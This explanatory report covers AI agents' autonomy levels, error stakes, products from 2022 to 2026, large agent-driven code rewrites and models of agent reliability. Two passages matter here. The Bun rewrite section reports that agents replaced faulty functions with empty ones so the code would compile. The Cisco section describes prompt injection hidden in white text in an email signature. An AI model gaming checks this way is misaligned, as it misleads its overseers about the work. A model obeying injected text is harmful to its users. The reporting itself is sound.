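# AI agents from prototype to everyday work: how much autonomy they have and what their errors cost

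## What AI agents are, and what autonomy and stakes mean

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to take actions towards a goal. The system is nearly always a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces text, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A tool is any software the model can operate by producing the right text, such as a web search, an email account or a company's payment system. In 2022 agents were research demonstrations. By 2026 companies were using them to write software, answer customers and update business records, and people had begun to let them work with less supervision. The harm an error actually does depends partly on the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it decides and acts without a person's direction or approval, and partly on the stakes, meaning how much harm the error could do.

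### The agent loop

Take an online shop that uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for the money back. The shop's software passes the message to the model, together with the shop's refund policy and a list of tools: one looks up an order, one issues a payment, one sends an email and one hands the case to an employee. The work then runs like this:

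1. The model reads the message and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the inputs for it. Here it calls the look-up tool with the customer's order number.
2. Ordinary software runs the look-up and adds the result to the text in front of the model: one kettle, $40, delivered nine days ago.
3. The model reads the result, finds that the order falls within the policy's 30-day limit, and calls the payment tool for $40. The payment system returns a confirmation.
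4. The model calls the email tool with a message telling the customer that the money is on its way.
5. With nothing left to do, the model produces a reply that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes the same kind of loop and lists other conditions that end it, such as an error or a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

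A tool's result is usually the only information a model has about what its last action did. If a look-up returns "no such order", the model can correct its mistake. But a payment system confirms a payment to the wrong customer in exactly the same way as a payment to the right one. The confirmation shows that the action went through, but often not whether it was the right action.

Refunds are a realistic case. OpenAI lists refund approval among the tasks that suit agents, because it calls for judgement about exceptions, and Anthropic names customer support, refunds included, as one of two particularly promising uses. (The other is coding.)

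### Chatbots, structured workflows and open-ended agents

A chatbot without tools could only talk to the customer with the cracked kettle. It could explain the refund policy, perhaps wrongly, and link to a form. Its mistakes would do harm only if somebody acted on them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish chatbots, which often cause harm through the people who act on their output, from agents, which can cause it directly.

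In a structured workflow, people fix the steps in advance and the model carries out some of them. The shop's programmers might write code that has the model identify refund requests among incoming messages and find the order number in each. The code then checks the date and the amount, makes the payment, and has the model draft the email. The model can still misread a message, but it can't skip the date check, because the code runs that step.

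An open-ended agent has the same tools but no fixed order for using them. Suppose the customer adds that a second kettle in the same parcel looks damaged too, and that a neighbour signed for the parcel. The agent can look up both items, ask for a photograph, or pass the case to an employee, even though nobody wrote a rule for this situation. This freedom also lets it act in ways nobody planned for, and Anthropic warns of higher costs and compounding errors.

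There is no settled line between a workflow and an agent. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems" and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. OpenAI also requires that the model control how the work proceeds. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could change things on a computer as well as read them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, defines an agent much more broadly, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

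So a refund process in which the model only calls the payment tool at one fixed point, and decides nothing else, is an agent under the wide definition but probably not under OpenAI's. Any count of agents therefore depends on the definition used. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) found no consensus on what an agent is, and observes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy.

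### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most useful scale of autonomy. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. The "user" is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In the refund case, it makes more sense to treat the shop's employee as the user, since the customer can't oversee the agent and has an obvious interest in what it decides.

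| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee works the case and asks for help with parts of it, such as a summary of the customer's messages. The agent may suggest a refund but does not issue one unasked. | Plan everything; start or accept each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the employee edits it. The agent checks the order while the employee telephones the courier. | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
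| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks for advice: the return is two days late and the customer has bought here for years, so what would the shop prefer? | Give opinions and request changes, without taking over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the case and contacts the employee only when it gets stuck or reaches an action on a list, such as a payment above $100. | Accept or refuse; set the list beforehand |
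| 5 | Observer | The agent checks, pays and emails with no one's involvement. | Read the log; switch the whole agent off |

The consultant and approver roles are easy to confuse. A consultant answers an open question, while an approver accepts or refuses a finished decision, which is quick but easy to do badly. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and about agents that fail to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

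An observer, at level 5, has even less control, since the off-switch stops every refund, including the good ones. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except when the agents run in a closed environment where their actions cannot affect anything outside. The version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* published by the Knight First Amendment Institute adds another exception, for material so complex that a person who stepped in would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. Level 1, the lowest, suits expert work in which mistakes are expensive and somebody has to answer for them.

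IMDA condensed the scheme into four degrees of human involvement, using payments as an example. When agent and human collaborate, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment. When the human's role is only to approve, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. So in the shop, raising the approval threshold from $0 to $100 can be enough to move the agent up a level.

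### Design decision or outcome of use

Feng and colleagues explain their five levels of autonomy using an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level, and only the user's role changes. This illustrates their main claim, that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A very capable model has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended if its job is narrow enough.

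They also separate autonomy from the power to act. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with a calculator as its only tool has a lot of autonomy but can hardly affect the world. IMDA draws a similar distinction and calls the range of available actions the "action-space".

Anthropic's researchers describe autonomy as something that emerges from a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn that requirement off, and the model sometimes stops on its own to ask a question.

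Both accounts imply that an agent's autonomy can't be determined from its model alone. One looks at how the product is designed, while Anthropic's looks at how people use it. If a tired employee presses an approval button 300 times a day, the agent is level 4 by design but close to level 5 in practice. Estimating risk requires knowing how the agent is used in practice, which favours Anthropic's account. But design still sets limits, because even a careful employee cannot approve payments one by one in a product that has no approval step.

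Even an agent's design rarely fixes its autonomy at a single level. Staufer and colleagues placed ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites through a virtual browser, at levels 2 to 4. They placed the Breeze agents from HubSpot, a business software company, at levels 1 to 3 during setup and at level 5 once a change in the data triggers them automatically.

Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it is measured. Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by running it on test tasks with no human help, then adding help step by step until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But a better model needs less help, so swapping one in could raise the agent's level with no change to its design. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle, not how much it has.

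### The four parts of stakes

The harm an error can do has four parts, and the refund agent shows each of them.

- **Severity** is how bad the harm is for each person or business it touches. Overpaying by $40 is a nuisance, and overpaying by $4,000 may wipe out a small shop's profit for the week.
- **Reach** is how many people, accounts or systems the error touches. If the agent misreads one order, one customer suffers. If it misreads the refund policy, so does every customer who writes in until somebody corrects it.
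- **Delay before detection** is how long the error goes unnoticed. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses will complain the same day. Customers whom it overpays mostly won't, and the shop may find out only when it reconciles its accounts.
- **Reversibility** is whether anyone can undo the effect. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken payment, with some trouble. It cannot unsend the email, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

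Lawmakers and companies use much the same list. The criteria in Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include how intense a harm is, whether it can affect multiple people, and whether the outcome can easily be corrected or reversed. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It says actions such as large refunds should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows. IMDA notes that actions that create obligations, such as contracts or sales, are hard to reverse. It also covers delay in its discussion of speed, warning that agents decide so fast that oversight may fail to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

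High autonomy does not imply high stakes. Anthropic rated the autonomy and risk of uses it found in its customers' traffic. Automatic checks on whether a computer system was healthy ran with almost no human involvement and at very low risk, which makes sense because if one check misses a fault, the next may well catch it. Retrieving patients' medical records for people who asked for them had low autonomy but higher risk. A single mistake can show a record to the wrong person, and that disclosure can't be undone.

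Not everyone separates autonomy from stakes. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, and they treat impact and oversight as attributes of autonomy. A single scale makes products easier to compare, but it may give similar scores to the health check and the records look-up, whose dangers have little in common. IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that make an error more likely and reversibility among those that affect how severe it is, which is closer to how this report uses the terms. The two are not fully separate, because taking a person out of a task also removes someone who might have noticed the mistake.

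An organisation that assesses stakes separately from autonomy can use the stakes to decide how much autonomy to give an agent. IMDA describes the case of Dayos, a Singapore automation company that uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and access requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as corrections to the way systems exchange data, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must sign off before anything changes. Production deployments and security changes are in the highest-risk tier.

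Dayos treats the whole bottom tier as reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample of it every two weeks. That seems optimistic for access requests, because an administrator can revoke an impostor's access in a minute but can't undo what the impostor read in the two weeks before the audit.

### Other basic terms

Approval and monitoring are forms of oversight. With approval, a person must accept an action before the agent takes it. With monitoring, the agent acts freely while a person watches and can interrupt. A turn is the work the agent does from one human input until it next stops.

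An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate from the independent evaluator METR that put the time horizon of its model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. This means the model failed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long, regardless of how long the model itself ran.

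A prototype is a demonstration, a pilot is a limited trial with real users, and production is regular use in real work. Published figures do not always separate them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts both pilots and production systems as "deployed", and 6 of its 20 case studies were pilots. The teams interviewed for the paper often started with their own employees as users, because errors had less serious consequences there and someone was on hand to catch them. Two refund agents can run the same code but have different stakes if one drafts payments for the shop's staff to review and the other pays customers directly.

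## The product record: from research prototypes to working tools, 2022 to 2026

The agent loop has hardly changed since 2022, but models now stay on task better, and developers have connected them to more of the systems people use at work. Both changes let people hand over longer pieces of work before checking the result.

### Prototypes, 2021 to 2024

In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 that could look things up before answering instead of relying only on what it had learned in training. WebGPT used a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links and quoting passages, and it attached the quotations to its answer as references. OpenAI trained it on recordings of people doing the same task, and then on human judgements about which of two answers was better. It couldn't submit forms, so it couldn't easily do anything worse than give a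 wrong answer.

In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method that could work without extra training. A prompt with a few worked examples got an ordinary LLM to write a line of reasoning, take an action, receive the result and repeat. The written reasoning helped the model keep track of a plan and change it if a search found nothing, for example. Anyone with access to a good model could now make a simple agent by writing a page-long prompt.

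The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023. The user typed in up to five goals, and the program repeatedly prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 for the next command, ran it and fed back the result. The commands could search the web, write files and run code. By default the user had to authorise each one, but a "continuous mode" skipped this step. AutoGPT's documentation warned that an agent in this mode might run forever.

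AutoGPT often repeated the same steps without making progress. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so a few web pages filled the space and earlier steps dropped out. An agent with no record of a search would run it again. AutoGPT stored old results in a separate memory and retrieved those that looked relevant, but it could easily retrieve the wrong ones. GPT-4 also had little or no training in carrying a task through dozens of actions, and a goal such as "grow the business" had no clear end point.

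Coding gave agents better feedback than tasks such as processing refunds, because a program's tests often fail when the code is wrong. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, a coding agent with its own command line, editor and browser. Princeton researchers released SWE-agent a few weeks later and found that the underlying model did better with tools designed for it, such as an editor that showed about a hundred lines at a time and rejected edits with syntax errors. Both agents could fix bugs reported in real software projects without human help, but they succeeded less than one time in seven.

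### The first products, 2024 and 2025

Until October 2024, an agent could generally use only software that a programmer had connected to it. That month Anthropic released "computer use" to developers as a public test. The model received screenshots and responded with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so in principle it could operate any program with a graphical interface. Anthropic called the feature experimental and error-prone, and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks.

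In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator to consumers, an agent that used a web browser to do tasks such as ordering groceries or filling in forms. At first, only American subscribers to ChatGPT's most expensive plan could use it. Operator handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email.

Claude Code followed in February 2025 as a limited preview. It worked in the programmer's command line, where it could search a project, edit files, run tests and submit changes. OpenAI released the cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, in May. Each Codex task ran in its own closed-off copy of the project on OpenAI's servers, typically for one to thirty minutes, and a programmer could start several at once. OpenAI has used the name Codex for several things. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes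 an OpenAI employee who defines it as the company's "software engineering agent, available through multiple interfaces".

Claude Code's default settings had a person approve actions one by one. With cloud Codex, the person reviewed a finished change, along with a record of the commands and tests behind it, and then approved or rejected it. This required much less attention, but a misunderstanding at the start could go unnoticed for half an hour. In an isolated copy of the project, such a mistake wasted little more than that time.

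### The technical changes behind the products

Training on whole tasks was probably the most important change. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, software scores the outcomes, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI trained the model behind cloud Codex this way on real coding tasks, and the model learned to run a project's tests repeatedly until they passed. Practice on whole tasks also rewards a model for noticing a failed step and recovering from it, whereas text written by people mostly contains finished work. However, the model learns to satisfy whatever the software measures, which may not be quite what its users want.

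**Context management** addressed AutoGPT's forgetting. Models came to accept far more text at once, and developers added compaction, in which the agent replaces a long history with a summary. *Inside the machine*, Vaughan's guide to Codex, covers compaction as one of Codex's main parts, and GitHub announced context management for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, in its January 2026 release notes. A summary can still omit something important, such as an instruction from the first hour. Partly for this reason, programmers keep standing instructions in files the agent can reread.

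A main agent can give part of a task to a **subagent**, another instance of the model that starts with an empty context and returns only its result. At an event in December 2025, an OpenAI engineer had Codex translate Bazel Diff, a tool that works out which parts of a program need rebuilding, into another programming language. Codex started subagents, kept a long-running plan, and created a "watchdog" agent to check the work against the requirements. Tibo Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex, said in a 2026 podcast interview that 100 agents sometimes contribute to one project over a weekend, according to Long Yue's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

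**Standard connectors** gave agents access to business systems, and each connector that can change records adds to the harm an error could do. Before connectors were standardized, a company with five AI products and twenty internal systems might have needed a hundred separate connections. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that each system would need only one. Cisco's *Agents of change* (2025) describes how an agent uses MCP. The agent first requests a list of a system's tools, which might include, for example, network health and device status. It then requests one of those tools for a particular router. The system validates the request, runs the tool and returns the result, such as a slow connection between two sites. GitHub's release notes show that by February 2026 Copilot CLI shipped with a built-in connector to GitHub and supported any others the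 user added.

**Permission settings** gave users options between approving every action and approving none. The command-line version of Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had three modes at launch. In the first, the agent asked before it edited a file or ran a command. In the second, it edited freely but asked before running commands. In the third, it did both without asking, but only inside the project's folder and without network access. The third mode limits the possible damage instead of requiring approval, which is sensible as long as the work can stay in one folder.

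### Agents for office work in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026, first as a preview for subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan. It applied Claude Code's technology to office work. Without using a command line, a user could give it access to a folder and ask it to sort the files, turn photographs of receipts into a spreadsheet or draft a report from scattered notes. Anthropic warned that Cowork could delete files if it misread an instruction. Add-ons for jobs such as sales, finance and legal work followed within weeks. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT Work, which Sottiaux describes as the full Codex system running on a powerful computer in the cloud.

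Cisco, which makes networking equipment, planned to give every employee a personal AI agent from the start of its new financial year at the end of July. Its chief financial officer, Mark Patterson, described the plan in an interview for Estrada's *Cisco is rolling out AI agents* (2026), published in Fortune. The system chooses a model for each request so that simple ones don't use up expensive computing, and much of it runs on Cisco's own machines. Cisco doesn't publish the cost separately. Patterson uses his own agent mainly to compare Cisco's finances with those of its competitors.

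Cisco formally announced the assistant, MyAgent, on 27 August. It works across Outlook, Webex, Jira and SharePoint, which hold the company's email, meetings, task lists and documents. In *Cisco Gave 90,000 Employees an AI Agent. Which Skill Expires First?* (2026), Goryachev, a former Cisco manager, writes that an employee sets an objective, and the agent coordinates the steps and returns with the result. The article quotes the executive in charge, who described the change as a move to "supervised autonomous workflows". Cisco's *MyAgent and the rise of ambient intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase "secure, autonomous AI assistance" in its summary line. MyAgent's autonomy depends on which actions wait for an employee's approval, which is not clear from either phrase.

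DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software business, listed the IT department's security conditions for AI agents in *How Cisco Secures Personal AI Assistants for 90,000 Employees* (Bronsdon, 2026). The department wanted to secure every prompt going in or out, run each agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and keep each employee's agent separate from everyone else's. It also wanted to check the tools that agents call and the "skills", or reusable instruction files, that employees bring in.

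Sampath's main example of a threat is email, which is usually the first thing people connect to an agent. An attacker can hide instructions in white text at the bottom of an email signature, where a person won't see them. "Your agent's going to read that," he says. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model receives the user's request and the attacker's text through the same channel. WebGPT could also encounter hostile text, but it couldn't send email. Some employees had connected outside agents without asking IT, and Cisco now blocks agent features in products it hasn't approved.

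### Bun: half a million lines in eleven days

The most detailed public account of a large agent project is Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and is downloaded over 22 million times a month. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did the rewriting. Sumner works for the model's developer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

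Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Bun's programmers kept making small mistakes in doing this, which caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it.

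Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and had the result written down as a guide. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One instance of Claude wrote each translation, two others looked only for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once and produced some 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

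In the early runs, agents sharing a copy of the project ran commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Sumner judged that instructions were not enough for tests that could exhaust a machine, so he had the operating system enforce limits on memory and processing, though the machine still crashed several times.

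Sumner mostly watched the agents, read samples of their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. He didn't approve individual edits. His main decision was to merge the new code into the project on 14 May, 11 days after the start. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, not counting his own time or any costs after the merge.

Much of the checking relied on Bun's existing tests, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in and so could be run on both the old and the new version. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that all of them passed on every platform before the merge, with none deleted or skipped. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent driven codebase rewrites*, gives the pass rate as 99.8%. Sumner's figure is probably more accurate for the time of the merge, since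 he checked it himself and wrote a month later.

The new version passed the tests but still had new faults. Sumner's team knew of 19 by July and had fixed them all. In one case an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original code had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

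Vaughan calls the project a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves, and points to 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, stretches of code where Rust's compiler relaxes some of its checks. These blocks weaken the case for switching to Rust, but Sumner says they make up about 4% of the code and are mostly single lines, often calls to older C and C++ libraries. The old Zig code had no such labels, so the count isn't evidence that the new code is less safe. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticizes Sumner more than the agents. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) describes Sumner's early habit of taking on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, "leading to mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". If that is right, some of the bugs that motivated the rewrite came from how Sumner's team worked and not from the language.

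The rewrite reached ordinary users through Claude Code, which has run on the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June. Willison confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Bun's own users could still get the Rust version only as a test release when Sumner published his account on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge.

### GitHub: a rewrite in 128 pieces

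GitHub, the code-hosting company, used its Copilot agent to rewrite the software that runs the agent. That software was in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and is now more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes the rewrite as unaffordable before agents.

GitHub's rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, much longer than Bun's, mainly because GitHub replaced the program in pieces, while Sumner had replaced his all at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that a standard interface let the remaining TypeScript call the new Rust code, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to join the old and new code, but it makes a fault easier to trace to the last piece replaced, and easier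 to reverse.

Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes in 128 pull requests (bundles of proposed changes that someone can accept or reject). If these contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Nobody reads that much code closely nine times a week for three months, so the tests must have done much of the checking here too.

One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the project. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. News coverage reduced this to one engineer and $120,000. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, sets out to separate that account from what happened. It leaves out the team's wages, and reviewing 800,000 lines may well have cost more than generating them.

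Both projects were translations, so an existing program defined the right answer. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a harder case, in which agents built a new product from an empty project, with no such standard. After five months it had about a million lines of code. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. This suggests agents can also build large projects from scratch, though counts of lines and pull requests don't measure the product's quality.

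### The limits of launches and success stories

Nearly all of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, GitHub sells Copilot, and Cisco, which calls MyAgent a blueprint for its customers, sells products for securing agents. Their figures may still be accurate, and Sumner's list of 19 faults is unusually frank. But commercial interest affects which projects the public hears about, because a company that spends $150,000 on a rewrite and then abandons it has little reason to publicize it.

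Engineer's Codex cites five large rewrites from 2026, at Shopify, X, Bun, Discord and GitHub, as evidence that AI has changed the economics of software. At least two, Shopify's and Discord's, were still under way when they were announced. Even five completed rewrites would not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many companies attempted one.

The savings are also uncertain, since they rest on estimates of work that nobody did by hand. Programmers usually underestimate how long such work will take. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes eighteen or more, because the old program keeps gaining features while the team copies it. Sumner's estimate of a year may therefore understate what the agents saved. But the 11 days exclude the weeks of security review and repair that followed,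 so the true ratio could be higher or lower than the published one.

Cisco's figure of 90,000 is the number of employees who have an agent, so it doesn't show how many use one or for what. Cisco also reported that agent use on the underlying platform grew by nearly 350% in the quarter before the launch, but Goryachev's account gives no starting figure, so the growth could have started from a few hundred users. Cisco's own executives called adoption at this scale painful, according to Business Today's *Cisco to roll out AI agents to all 90,000 employees from August* (2026).

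## Why more autonomy can make errors more costly

An agent that works for longer between checks has more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can do harm for longer before anyone notices. Simple arithmetic shows how large these effects can be, but it relies on assumptions that don't hold for real agents, so the actual harm may be smaller or larger.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, and one wrong step spoils the whole task. Suppose also that the agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of whether it got the others right. The probability of getting every step right is then p^n. At p = 0.99, this is 90% for 10 steps but only 37% for 100.

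Small improvements also compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an agent with probability p of getting each step right can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success probability of s. For s = 50%, that is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long.

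If a check after every 10 steps catches and repairs 80% of the blocks containing a mistake, the risk of at least one uncorrected mistake falls from 63% to about 18%, with no improvement in the model. A block contains a mistake with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. A fifth of the faulty blocks get past the check, which leaves 1.9%. Over ten blocks, the chance that at least one mistake gets through is 1 − 0.981^10, or about 18%. Removing the check to give the agent more autonomy therefore more than triples the risk.

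Results alone make it hard to confirm that compounding errors caused a failure. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent answering questions about program code took 4.8 steps on average and got 25% of its answers right, while another method using the same model got 58% right. An agent that was 90% accurate at each step would succeed about 60% of the time over that many steps, so compounding could explain much of the gap. But the agent also wasted steps gathering information it didn't need, which is a different problem from compounding.

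### From errors to losses

The expected loss from an agent's mistakes is the probability of an error, times the probability that nobody catches it in time, times the harm it does. Suppose the refund agent has four steps to get right: the look-up, the decision under the policy, the payment and the email. At 99% accuracy per step, it mishandles about 3.9% of cases. If each error costs the shop $40 and nobody checks, the expected loss is $1.58 per refund. An employee who approves each payment and catches 80% of the errors reduces this to 32 cents.

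The employee's check saves $1.26 per refund, so it is worth having if it takes 50 cents of the employee's time. If the average error costs only $10, the check saves about 32 cents, and the shop would do better without it. More autonomy can therefore be the right choice even though it lets more errors through.

Autonomy can raise all three parts of the expected loss. A longer turn contains more steps, so an error is more likely. Without an approval step, fewer errors are caught. An error also does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent misreads the refund policy and overpays by $10 on each of the shop's 100 daily refunds. An employee who checks the records every day will find the problem after half a day on average, when it has cost $500, while one who checks every two weeks will find it after a week on average, when it has cost $7,000.

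Expected loss is an average, so it can hide a rare but very large loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $40,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $40, but only the $40,000 loss could close a small shop.

### The half-life model and its problems

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, applies the compounding idea to time. Ord measures a task by how many minutes a person would need for it, and assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, which statisticians call a constant hazard. If the agent gets through each minute with probability p, it completes a task of T minutes with probability p^T. Its 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so p^h = 1/2 and the success rate for a task of T minutes is 2^(−T/h). This is the formula for radioactive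 decay, with h as the half-life.

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of success at its time horizon, h, has a 25% chance at 2h. Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014h. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of nearly five hours, so its 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half and its 99% horizon about four minutes.

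The early data fitted the statistical model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than the statistical model predicted. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies around 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

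More recent agents fit the constant-hazard model less well. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.1, less than a third of the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. Some of the gap comes from the curve METR fits, which assumes near-perfect success on very short tasks. A few failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve, lowering the 80% horizon and raising the 50% one. The version of the curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives a ratio of about 0.19, still well below 0.32.

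Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. A shape number, k, sets the direction: at 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and only 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and withdrew the constant hazard, noting that most models had a k of about 0.6. The difference matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a time horizon of exactly five hours, the two curves predict:

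| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 1 hour 37 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Task length at 90% success | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Task length at 99% success | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 25% | 35% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling one implies that agents will succeed more often at very long tasks, but that the tasks they can get right 99% of the time are shorter. Even these figures are uncertain. Hamilton found that METR's own curve fits about as well as the Weibull, yet Ord calculates that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So a shop that wants 99% of its refunds handled correctly can't tell from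 a published time horizon whether an agent is good enough.

The falling hazard, which Hamilton reads as a sign that agents get better as a task goes on, could also come from averaging over easy and hard tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one, and half of all tasks are of each kind, it succeeds on 72.5% of one-hour tasks, 57.6% of two-hour tasks and 49.1% of three-hour tasks. The risk of failure appears to fall from about 20% in the second hour to about 15% in the third, although neither kind of task gets any safer, because the agent fails most hard tasks early and the runs that continue are mostly on easy ones.

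METR's results with GPT-5 are good evidence that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks close to the model's time horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success would therefore be a very poor estimate for most of these tasks, and running the agent again would not help on the ones it always fails.

Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026) proves that no curve of either type, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder in a longer task. An open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. A second model showed a larger drop on longer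 chains.

Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. These were arithmetic exercises without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the results suggest that checks have a second benefit, because once a person or program has confirmed the work so far, the agent can start the next part as a new task.

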